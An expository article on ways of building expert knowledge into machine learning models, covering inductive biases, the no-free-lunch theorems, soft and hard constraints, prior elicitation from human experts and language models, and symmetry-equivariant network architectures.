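# Building expert knowledge into machine learning models: labels, architecture and inductive biases

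## What expert knowledge is and where it enters a learned model

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Radiologists who help to build a tumour detector mark the tumours on a collection of scans, without having to describe what a tumour looks like. An algorithm then adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the radiologists'. Before the adjusting starts, people decide which scans to use, what to count as a tumour, what kind of program to adjust, and how to score its answers. Experts can introduce both knowledge and mistakes through any of these decisions.

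The field has no settled meaning for "expert knowledge". Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2022), in *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge*, found no accepted definition of the related term "domain knowledge" more specific than information about the problem. They count rules of thumb, taxonomies, probability distributions and causal connections among its forms. von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, are stricter and require the information to have been validated. Experiments validate a law of physics, while an expert's intuition is validated more loosely, through years of practice among other specialists. One of their examples is a cancer surgeon's experience that larger tumours go with more affected lymph nodes. A modeller can write this as an inequality and impose it on a model.

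### Learning from labelled examples

Most of the relevant methods are forms of supervised learning. Suppose a lake scientist wants to predict water temperature at any depth. Each training example pairs an input (the depth, the date and the recent weather) with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to reproduce. Here, the label is a thermometer reading. The modeller then picks a family of functions that turn inputs into temperatures, called the hypothesis set. It might contain only straight lines, or every function that a neural network of a certain size can compute. The model cannot learn a function outside this set, however much data it is given.

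A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels. For numerical predictions a common choice is the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², where ŷᵢ is the prediction for example i, yᵢ its label and N the number of examples. Training searches the hypothesis set for a function with a low loss, usually by changing the function's adjustable numbers in many small steps. A function's low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that it will predict well on new examples, because a flexible enough function could store every answer. The modeller therefore keeps some labelled examples, called the test data, out of training and measures the error on those.

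### Why the examples never settle the answer

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough that the possibilities can be counted. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19 as a clock's does at 12. The task is to predict the output for 0 from three observations, in which 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11.

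The rules f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit the observations, since the product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. Most people would guess f₁ and answer 0, but f₂ gives 9, because the product at 0 is −352, which wraps round to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they split evenly over the 19 possible answers for 0.

Learning theory favours small families of functions, since a function from a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck. In this arithmetic, f₁ is one of 361 straight lines and f₂ is one of 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, so family size gives no reason to prefer f₁. The second family looks rigged, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built it from f₂, but they argue that nothing formal separates the two families once the reader's own liking for straight lines is set aside. Preferring the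 simplest polynomial also does very badly on some functions, such as a step function that rounds every number down to the nearest ten.

A preference for straight lines is an inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Ting (2025) quotes this definition in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* and adds that Mitchell proved that a learning algorithm without such a basis can do no better than memorize. The term does not imply prejudice. An astronomer who fits a power law to the masses of black holes, without considering any other curve, is also using an inductive bias.

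The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, show that the need for knowledge beyond the data is general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of a bowl of oatmeal that is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Four combinations of answers are possible. Any prediction about the two bowls is wholly right under one combination, half right under two and wholly wrong under the last, so its average score is 50%, the same as a coin toss. The theorems extend this result to every yes-or-no problem and every learner.

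It implies that no method working from data alone can succeed on all problems, so every such method owes its successes to some inductive bias. Some methods may still do better than others on the problems people actually meet, and the same bias may work for many of those problems.

The second of these sentences needs defending, because people often cite the theorem for the opposite view. The 50% average comes from giving every conceivable labelling equal weight, which, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, amounts to assuming from the start that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that real data are very different. Real datasets compress well, which random labellings almost never do, and very different datasets seem to share this simplicity. When the researchers rearranged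 tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images, networks designed for pictures still generalized, though the tables have no spatial structure.

A broad preference for simple answers can therefore help a great deal on its own. It assumes that future problems will also have simple answers. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to a sequence of whole problems, so a record of simple problems cannot prove that the next one will be simple. An expert can offer a more specific reason to expect a certain kind of answer in a particular lake or disease. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses how a learner's performance depends on the problems it faces as an inner product, a sum that measures how well two lists of numbers line up. Roughly, one list describes the learner and the other describes which target functions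 are likely to occur. Narrow knowledge helps when the two line up, and how much it helps also depends on the amount of data.

### Four places where knowledge enters

von Rueden and colleagues use the name "informed machine learning" for methods that learn from data together with a separate, explicit source of prior knowledge. They sort these methods by the part of the process that the knowledge changes:

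- Training data: a physical simulation of the lake estimates the temperature, and the modeller adds the estimate to each example as an extra input.
- Hypothesis set: a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, on the assumption that an object stays the same object wherever it appears.
- Learning algorithm: an extra term in the loss penalizes predictions that put denser water above lighter water.
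- Final hypothesis, meaning the trained model: the modeller checks its predictions against the same density rule and discards or flags those that break it.

The density rule appears twice. Adding it to the loss changes what the model learns. Using it as a check afterwards leaves the model unchanged and catches only some of its errors, but this also limits the damage if the rule is wrong. Other surveys divide the process differently. Dash and colleagues use three headings (the input, the loss and the model's structure) and expect most real projects to combine them. The fourfold division is still used, for instance in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021), which applies it to methods for making models easier to explain.

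Older practice relied far more heavily on experts. Until the 1980s, much of artificial intelligence was reasoning with symbols, and in expert systems people wrote the rules themselves. By the 1990s, researchers were translating such rules into neural network connections and then refining them with data. Experts also designed features, the quantities that a learning algorithm received in place of raw data, such as counts of edge directions in an image patch. Networks that learn their own features have since replaced much of this work in vision and language, a history that the computer scientist Richard Sutton summed up in 2019 as "the bitter lesson".

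### Labels as assumptions

von Rueden and colleagues leave one common practice out of their survey. In standard active learning, an algorithm picks out the examples it is least sure of and asks a person to label them. They do not count this as informed learning because the person's knowledge serves "for label generation only". That is a reasonable way to keep a survey to a manageable size. It is a poor place to draw the line for anyone who wants to know how experts' mistakes get into models.

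The loss compares every prediction with a label, so training pushes the model towards whatever the label means. A hospital can label a scan by one radiologist's reading, by a majority of three readings or by a later biopsy. Each option assumes something about which source tracks the disease, even if the project treats the choice as part of data collection. A wrong assumption about labels is unusually hard to detect because nothing else in the dataset may contradict it, whereas a false law of physics in the loss will conflict with measurements such as temperature readings. The test labels normally come from the same source as the training labels, so the test error can look excellent even when the labels have the wrong meaning.

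The wording of a question is enough to change the labels that annotators give. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared annotators who answered a factual question about an item with annotators who judged whether the item broke a rule based on those facts. For example, a forum might ask whether a comment contains an obscenity, or whether it violates the forum's ban on obscene comments. The two groups gave different answers, and models trained on the factual labels had a notable error when they were used to judge violations. This error can arise without anyone making a factual mistake, if the project assumes that the two questions are interchangeable.

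### Beliefs about the world and preferences about outputs

Expert knowledge generally includes both facts and norms. A physicist who designs a model of moving bodies so that their total energy stays constant relies on a belief about the world. A doctor who ranks one chatbot reply above another because it urges the patient to seek care expresses a preference about the model's outputs.

Measurements of the bodies' motion can test the physicist's assumption, which fails for this system if friction drains their energy. Ting describes a less obvious case. Astronomers can infer the Milky Way's gravity from the motions of its stars if they assume that the stars' overall distribution stays steady over time. Real galaxies may not be in such a steady state, and better observations can reveal when they aren't.

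Only part of the doctor's preference can be tested that way. It depends on the belief that patients with these symptoms do better when a clinician sees them, which hospital records could support or refute. But it also depends on how many needless visits one caught emergency is worth. Two competent doctors could look at the same records and still disagree about that, and no later outcome would show which of them was right.

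Preferences do not fit easily within the definition of knowledge as validated information, but von Rueden and colleagues include them as human feedback. They observe that people who give such feedback usually do not have to explain it. This is convenient, but a modeller who receives only rankings from two experts cannot tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters, and more evidence will resolve only a disagreement about facts.

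### Hard and soft constraints

Whatever the expert supplies, the modeller must also decide how firmly to impose it. A hard constraint is an assumption that the model cannot violate, whatever the data. A soft constraint is an assumption that the model pays a penalty for violating. In its simplest form the loss with a soft constraint is

total loss = Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · K(f)

where L compares predictions with labels, K measures how badly the function f breaks the expert's rule, and the weight λ sets the price of breaking it. K needs no labels, so the modeller can evaluate it at depths where nobody has lowered a thermometer.

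*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that a soft constraint, imposed through a penalty, may be violated both during training and in use, while a hard constraint built into the model's architecture holds for every output.

The puzzle with 19 numbers shows how a guarantee can stop a model from learning the right rule. If an expert declares that the rule is a straight line, and a fourth observation then shows that 0 goes to 9, no straight line passes through all four points. A model that can represent only straight lines will always be wrong somewhere, however much data it gets. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) identified this danger in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*. If the language for describing concepts is a poor fit, the right concept may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn. A model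 that can use polynomials up to the third degree, and prefers the lowest degree that fits, avoids the problem here. After three observations it picks f₁, as the expert would. After the fourth it moves to f₂, the only rule available to it that fits all four.

When data and background knowledge contradict each other, a soft constraint can produce a reasonable compromise, according to *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025). Whether the compromise is reasonable depends on λ. In the formula above, the data term is a sum that grows with every example while the penalty keeps its scale, so enough data will override a mistaken rule. If the modeller averages the data term instead, as many programs do, extra examples no longer shift the balance, and a mistaken rule with a large λ can continue to influence the model however much data there is.

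Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that modellers should nearly always choose the soft form. In one demonstration, he fits data with a second-degree polynomial, a fifteenth-degree polynomial, and a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a penalty that rises with the degree of each term. The penalized polynomial matched or beat the other two on all three test problems at every dataset size. He also cites work on networks with a soft preference for a symmetry, such as rotation invariance. These often matched networks with the symmetry built in when the symmetry held exactly, and did much better when it held only roughly or not at all.

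This evidence is about accuracy, which is not always the expert's goal. An engineer whose controller must never exceed a pressure limit has little use for a model that stays within it only on average. Ting considers each physical principle separately and decides whether to build it in, penalize departures from it, or leave the model free to discover something else.

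## When an expert's prior helps and when it hurts: the arithmetic

The harm from a mistaken soft constraint is easiest to calculate when there is only one number to learn. Suppose a hospital wants to know t, the average fall in blood pressure that a new drug produces. A cardiologist guesses that t is m. The hospital then treats n patients, whose individual results vary around t with variance s². It could estimate t using only the patients' average, or it could choose a value between that average and m.

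The usual compromise treats the guess as if it were k extra patients who all had a result of exactly m:

estimate = w × (sample mean) + (1 − w) × m, where w = n/(n + k)

If k is 10 and the hospital treats ten patients, the guess and the data count equally. With 1,000 patients, the data get 99% of the weight. Minimizing the penalized loss from the previous section gives the same estimate if the loss is a sum of squared errors, the penalty is (estimate − m)², and λ equals k.

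The estimate above also has a Bayesian interpretation. A prior is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about t before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution, the posterior. If the cardiologist's prior is a bell curve centred on m with variance s²/k, and the patients' results also follow a bell curve, the posterior is centred on that estimate. A narrower prior means a larger k, so k measures how confident the cardiologist is.

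### Bias and variance

If the hospital repeated the trial with new patients, it would get a slightly different estimate each time. The variance of the estimate measures this spread. Its bias is the gap between the average of all those estimates and the truth. (This is a separate use of the word from "inductive bias", although a strong inductive bias often causes bias in this sense.) The sample mean has no bias, and its variance is s²/n. For the compromise,

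estimate − t = w × (sample mean − t) + (1 − w) × (m − t)

Squaring this and averaging over repeated trials gives

expected squared error = w²s²/n + (1 − w)²(m − t)²

The cross term vanishes because the sample mean is right on average. The first term is the variance, which is smaller than s²/n because w is below 1. The second is the squared bias. Even a terrible guess reduces the variance, because the guess is the same number in every repetition of the trial. But any guess that isn't exactly right also adds bias.

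### The break-even rule

The guess helps if the total is below s²/n, the error of the sample mean alone. Moving the variance terms to one side gives (1 − w)²(m − t)² < (1 − w²)s²/n. Dividing by (1 − w)² and substituting n/(n + k) for w leaves

(m − t)² < s²(1/n + 2/k)

Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, give an equivalent rule in reviewing 1994 work by Samaniego and Reneau. They point out that the rule tolerates poor guesses. If the guess gets 20% of the weight, it can be off by three times the standard error of the sample mean and the combined estimate will still be as accurate as the sample mean alone. The prior does worse than the data only when the person behind it is both "misguided" and "stubborn", meaning that the guess is poor and gets too much weight.

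The table shows the expected squared error when s = 10 and k = 10. In the last column, the hospital imposes the guess as a hard constraint, so it reports m whatever the patients' results are.

| Patients | Sample mean alone | Guess off by 2 | Guess off by 10 | Answer fixed at m, off by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.1 | 83.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.65 | 100 |
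| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 100 |

At ten patients, a guess helps if it is off by less than about 5.5. That threshold shrinks as the trial grows, but never below 4.5, so a guess closer than that helps a little at every sample size. A guess off by 5 helps until there are 20 patients and hurts slightly after that. The guess off by 10 helps only if the trial has a single patient. It nearly triples the error at ten patients but adds almost nothing to it by 1,000. With the hard constraint, the error stays at 100 however many patients there are, and a wrong symmetry built into a network's architecture can likewise cause error that more data doesn't remove.

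The hospital doesn't know m − t, so it can't use the rule to check a particular guess, but it can choose k. With k = 1 and ten patients, the guess off by 10 would reduce the error from 10 to 9.1, but the good guess, off by 2, would reduce it only to 8.3, compared with 3.5 at k = 10. A sensible k therefore depends on how far off this cardiologist's guesses usually are.

### Getting a prior out of an expert

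Few experts think in terms of k, so what they know has to be turned into probability distributions, a process statisticians call elicitation. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, argues that simply asking experts is not enough. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses about the number of Muslims in England and Wales in the 2011 census. About 90 of them gave the probability that it was above 8 million and then the probability that it was above 2 million, while a similar number answered in the reverse order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher average probabilities on both questions.

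O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, as a package of documents, templates and software for running such sessions. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes how it works in drug trials. A facilitator who knows about elicitation, and need not know about the drug, takes the experts through these steps:

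1. The experts learn about the process and about probability as a degree of belief.
2. Each expert gives judgements without seeing the others'. They might name quartiles, the values that split the possibilities into four equally likely ranges.
3. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows it to them, so that they can see what their numbers imply.
4. The group compares the distributions, and the experts explain their reasons and discuss where they differ.
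5. The group agrees on one prior, and the facilitator keeps a written record of the session.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that if the experts still disagree at the fifth step, the facilitator asks them for the prior of a "rational impartial observer" who has heard the whole discussion and seen all the evidence. This lets the group settle on a distribution that none of its members holds. The meeting still carries social risks. O'Hagan warns that junior experts may defer to senior ones, and that seeking consensus can make a group overconfident.

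### Overconfidence is too large a k

A calibrated expert's 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. In some of the studies that O'Hagan reviews, the figure was perhaps as low as 65%. Part of this gap may arise because researchers choose "interesting" quantities to ask about, and these may have surprising values. O'Hagan also suspects that people don't distinguish 95% from other high levels of confidence. In a small experiment, he asked people for an upper limit on the time a taxi would take to reach Heathrow. They gave about 90 minutes on average, whether he had first asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of.

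The largest body of evidence on working experts comes from a rival protocol, Roger Cooke's Classical Model. The analyst mixes the real questions with "seed" questions whose answers they already know, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on those. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 such studies, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. For 383 of the 516 experts, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that their stated probabilities were accurate.

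Experts can fail this test through overconfidence, but also by giving intervals that are too wide or consistently too high. The test also assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score if several questions depend on one unusual event. Still, bad luck with questions is unlikely to explain all the failures. When Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels did not reproduce the differences between real experts, so some people seem to be reliably better at this. Weighting experts by their test performance beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on held-back seed questions. The gain came from narrower distributions, while equal weights were slightly better calibrated.

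The break-even rule shows how much harm overconfidence does. Suppose the cardiologist's guesses typically miss by 5, so that the average squared miss is 25. A calibrated prior then has variance 25, and since the variance is s²/k, k should be 100/25 = 4. Now suppose the cardiologist's 95% intervals contain the truth only 65% of the time. If the misses follow a bell curve, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of 2.1. The prior's variance is therefore too small by a factor of 2.1², or about 4.4, which raises k from 4 to about 17.6.

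With ten patients and no prior, the expected squared error is 10. A well-calibrated prior from the cardiologist lowers it to 7.1. An overconfident prior based on the same knowledge raises it to 11.5, so the hospital would have done better to ignore that prior.

A prior helps on average at every sample size as long as k is no more than twice its honest value. This follows from the rule because (m − t)², averaged over many guesses, equals s² divided by the honest k. At twice the honest value, the expert's 95% intervals contain the truth about 83% of the time. If k is more than twice its honest value, the prior does harm once the dataset is large enough, although the harm becomes negligible when the dataset is very large. If k is too small, the prior still helps but uses only part of what the expert knows.

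### Priors from language models

Formal elicitation takes a lot of experts' time, and researchers have begun to ask language models for priors instead. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, did this for linear models, which multiply each input by a coefficient and add up the results. They wrote one request, had a language model rephrase its two parts ten times each, and combined the parts into 100 versions. For each version, a language model gave a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. The final prior for each coefficient was a mixture of the 100 resulting bell curves. They compared it with a standard prior that had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every coefficient.

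The most useful test of the elicited priors used private data on urinary tract infections in people with dementia, which the language models could not have memorized. The data covered 371 labelled days from 78 people. The elicited priors gave better accuracy at every training size. With about 15 labels, they matched the peak accuracy of the standard prior, which took 220 more days of the study to reach it. The gains varied more on other datasets. On a heart disease dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly returned the standard prior, so there was no gain. On an artificial problem where the prompt contained the formula, the elicited prior cut the error about tenfold after five examples but made no difference after 20.

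A fixed prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is a weak baseline, because a statistician can keep the mean at 0 and estimate the standard deviation from the data. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, compared elicited priors with the best of several methods of this kind. They also assembled 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent to be in the language models' training data. With 20 training examples, the elicited prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8%. The advantage fell to 2.2% at 50 examples and disappeared by 100.

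They then tested the elicited prior on 18 more problems, chosen by rules fixed in advance. With 20 examples, the prior clearly helped on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and hurt on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated, so no expert could have done well from the descriptions either. All 18 tests used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might do better.

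Language models seem to predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Zou and Liu described three problems with known formulas, including pressure loss along a pipe, but left out the formulas. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but its magnitudes were inaccurate.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) in effect measured the honest k by asking six models for priors on 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The priors were worth about five samples from the underlying data. The stated k is usually far higher. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven models, and their 95% intervals contained the truth between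 9% and 44% of the time. More capable models did better, but more reasoning effort had no consistent benefit. By the same bell-curve calculation as for the cardiologist, 44% means that the stated k is about 11 times too large, and 9% means about 300 times.

A prior worth five readings, with k inflated 11 times, would on average make the estimate worse from the seventh reading onwards. The priors in *OpenEstimate* were less overconfident than this. Adding one model's priors to between 5 and 30 samples gave a better estimate than the samples alone in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and the sample size. Newer models are still overconfident, at least on the related task of estimating causal effects from data. In *CausalDS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time.

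Asking again does not help much. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors in repeated answers, in answers to rephrased prompts, and in answers from Anthropic's and Google's models. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Much of the shared error arises because the models' answers reflect how each input relates to the outcome on its own, whereas a coefficient describes that input's effect with the other inputs held fixed. An analyst who pools 20 answers as if they came from independent experts multiplies k by 20 and leaves the miss as large as before. The mixture in *AutoElicit* avoids inflating k, since mixing bell curves doesn't make them narrower, but its 100 rephrasings add little knowledge.

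One of two ways to bring k down is to stretch the model's intervals. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions, with known answers, to calculate how far to stretch them, and coverage on the rest came close to 95% in most cases. This is a simpler version of Cooke's seed questions. It corrects the average level of confidence, but analysts can't use it to identify which guesses deserve more trust, and Renda and colleagues found only a weak link between models' confidence and their accuracy.

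Zou and Liu's method keeps the model's guesses and ignores its stated confidence. It measures how far the guesses lie from estimates based on the data alone, subtracts the distance expected by chance, and sets k from what remains. A single distance is noisy, so the method works better when there are several coefficients to compare. On an air-quality dataset where the elicited prior had raised the error by 17.5%, the method reduced that increase to 4.3%. On the three benchmarks where the guesses were good, it lost between 0.5% and 2.5% in accuracy compared with using the model's stated confidence.

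## Building a known symmetry into the architecture

Experts often know that a certain change to the input makes no difference to the answer. A pathologist knows that rotating a slide doesn't change whether it shows a tumour, and a chemist knows that a molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way the molecule faces. A modeller can build such a symmetry into a network's architecture, the fixed plan of its calculations. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in that plan, but not the plan itself, so a symmetry in the architecture is a hard constraint.

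### One small filter for the whole image

Convolutional networks, used mostly for images, are the standard example. Suppose one layer takes a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels and produces a feature map, a grid of the same size that records where some pattern occurs. If the layer is fully connected, each of the 784 outputs has a separate weight for each of the 784 pixels, so there are 614,656 weights to learn.

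Two assumptions shrink this number. Locality means that each output depends only on a small patch of pixels, say 3 × 3. That leaves nine weights per output, or 7,056 in all, if a border of blank pixels is added so that outputs at the edge have full patches too. Weight sharing means that every output uses the same nine weights, called a filter. The layer slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels under them and adds the results. A layer normally has many filters, but 20 of them still need only 180 weights. Since the same filter is used at every position, a network that learns to detect a cat's ear in one corner of its training photographs can also detect ears in the other corners.

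Locality is sometimes enough without weight sharing. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) considers tasks where the answer depends on a short pattern of neighbouring inputs, and proves that a network with locality but separate weights at each position can learn them as well as a convolutional network can. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) calculates what sharing adds in a simplified setting where a convolutional network produces the labels. If the contents of the P positions in an image are uncorrelated, a network with shared weights learns exactly P times faster than one without. Correlation between positions can reduce this advantage, and nearby patches of a real photograph tend to look alike.

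### From shifts to rotations and reorderings

If someone moves the cat three pixels to the right, a convolutional layer's feature map also moves three pixels to the right, apart from effects at the edges. The name for this property is equivariance, and the general equation is

f(gx) = g f(x)

where x is the input, g is a transformation such as a shift, and f is the layer or the whole network. Transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output.

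The proof for shifts takes one line. In a single row of pixels, the output at position u is Σ x(v) w(v − u), where w is the filter and the sum runs over positions v. Shifting the row by t replaces x(v) with x(v − t), and

Σ x(v − t) w(v − u) = Σ x(v) w(v − (u − t))

The right-hand side is the output that the original row gave at u − t, so the output has moved by t as well.

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the transformation doesn't change the output, so f(gx) = f(x). A pathologist might want invariance for detecting whether a slide contains a tumour, since rotating the slide shouldn't change the answer, but equivariance for mapping the tumour's outline, which should rotate with the slide. The network in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) can produce either kind of output, depending on how its last layer combines the feature maps.

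An ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation, because a filter that detects vertical edges misses horizontal ones. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solve this by applying every filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, so each filter produces four feature maps. Rotating the image a quarter turn rotates each map and moves it to the next place in the cycle of four. Later layers treat these sets of four maps in the same way. After the last layer, the network keeps only the largest of the four values at each position, which discards the orientation. The same construction works for any suitable group, which is a set of transformations where doing any two in a row gives another member of the set and every member can be undone by a member of the set. Adding mirror images, for example, gives eight copies of each filter.

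Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits at random angles, with 10,000 training images. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of test images, and the rotating version misclassified 2.28% with about the same number of weights. A version that discarded orientation after every layer misclassified 3.21%. Equivariance is more useful than invariance inside a network because whether a loop and a line fit together as a 6 depends on their orientations, which later layers can't recover once an early layer has discarded them. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation. Ten filters in four orientations produce 40 feature maps, compared with 20 in the ordinary network, so most layers do about four times as many multiplications.

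The transformations can also be non-geometric, such as reordering a list. The atoms of a molecule have no natural order, so a model that receives them as a list should predict the same energy for every ordering. In a linear model with d inputs, this condition forces all the weights to be equal, which leaves one weight to learn instead of d.

### How much data a correct symmetry saves

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that building in a correct symmetry lowers a model's expected error. Any predictor is the sum of a part that respects the symmetry and a part that averages to zero over the group's transformations. If the true function respects the symmetry, and transformed inputs are as common as the originals, the second part only adds error. Removing it lowers the expected squared error by exactly that part's average squared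 size. A correct symmetry therefore reduces variance without adding bias.

For a linear model fitted by least squares to n examples, with n above d + 1, the average improvement is

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and dim A counts the independent directions that the symmetry rules out. (The formula assumes independent, bell-curve inputs with equal variances.) Take 20 inputs, 50 examples and σ² = 1. Without any symmetry, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is 20/29, or 0.69. Indifference to order rules out 19 of the 20 directions and removes 0.66 of that error. A weaker symmetry, under which flipping the sign of the first input changes nothing, rules out one direction and removes 0.03. With 1,000 examples there is only about 0.02 to remove, so even a very strong symmetry adds little.

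Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the theory to kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit curved functions. The error they derive is proportional to

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here s measures how smooth the true function is, while V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after merging all inputs that the symmetry treats as the same. A finite group with |G| members divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. With four rotations, for example, 1,000 examples have the same effect as 4,000 without the symmetry.

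A continuous group can also lower the dimension d, which makes the error fall faster as data accumulate. If the temperature on an idealized planet depends only on latitude, merging all points at the same latitude turns the two-dimensional surface into a one-dimensional line from pole to pole. When s is 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data instead of 32.

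These results are for large samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) shows that the gain approaches the group's size only as the dataset grows. It also shows that a finite group doesn't remove the need for enormous datasets when the inputs have many dimensions and the function is rough. In practice, enlarging the group soon stops helping. On rotated digits, the networks in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) had an error of 2.87% with no built-in rotations, 1.02% with four, 0.84% with eight and 0.83% with twenty.

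Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to measure the gain directly. Each input was a point in a flat ring, and its label came from a pattern of alternating sectors that repeated up to 12 times per turn. In theory, doubling the number of repeats should double the advantage of a network with the matching symmetry, which is a slope of 1 when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Adly estimated a slope of 1.28, but the more conservative of two intervals ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a rerun with more closely spaced dataset sizes gave −0.82. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the predicted rate.

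A control in the same study gave clearer evidence. Adly averaged a network's outputs over the same number of rotations but spaced them at 0.7 times the correct angle, and this network did worse than one with no built-in symmetry. The benefit evidently came from having the right symmetry, not just from constraining the network.

Data augmentation is the usual alternative to a built-in symmetry. Adly's augmented network was trained on every rotated copy but given only one view of each test point, and it failed to reach the target accuracy in cases where the network with the built-in symmetry reached it. When the augmented network also averaged its outputs over the rotations at test time, the two networks matched exactly, because they were then doing the same calculation.

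### The error floor under a wrong symmetry

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, ask what happens when the model's symmetry doesn't match the task's. They classify each pair of an input x and a transformation g:

- Correct equivariance: the transformed input gx can occur in the data, and its true answer is the one that the symmetry implies.
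- Incorrect equivariance: gx can occur, but its true answer is different.
- Extrinsic equivariance: gx never occurs.

A single task, such as classifying handwritten digits, can contain correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry. A 0 rotated by 180 degrees is still a 0, so the symmetry is correct for 0s. A 6 becomes a 9, so the symmetry is incorrect for 6s. An upside-down 4 isn't a digit anyone writes, so the symmetry is extrinsic for 4s.

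Incorrect equivariance puts a floor under the error. An input's orbit is the set of all inputs that the group can turn it into, and an invariant model has to give the whole orbit a single label. It does best by choosing the label with the most probability behind it. The "total dissent" of the orbit is the probability of all its members with other labels:

k(orbit) = min over labels y of Σ p(z) · [f(z) ≠ y]

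The sum runs over the inputs z in the orbit, p(z) is the probability of z, and the bracket is 1 if the true label f(z) differs from y and 0 otherwise. Adding up k over all orbits gives the lowest error that any invariant model can reach.

Wang and colleagues work through a case with four possible inputs, where the symmetry swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. A model with this symmetry built in must give both inputs in a pair the same label. The inputs x₀ and x₁ have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, while x₂ and x₃ share a label and account for the remaining 0.3. If the model gives the first pair x₁'s label, it is wrong 30% of the time, and if it gives them x₀'s label, it is wrong 40% of the time. It can label the second pair correctly, so its lowest possible error rate is 0.3.

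The model can't give x₀ and x₁ different labels, so more data can't lower this floor, just as it couldn't when the answer was fixed at the cardiologist's guess. A larger network with the same symmetry has the same problem.

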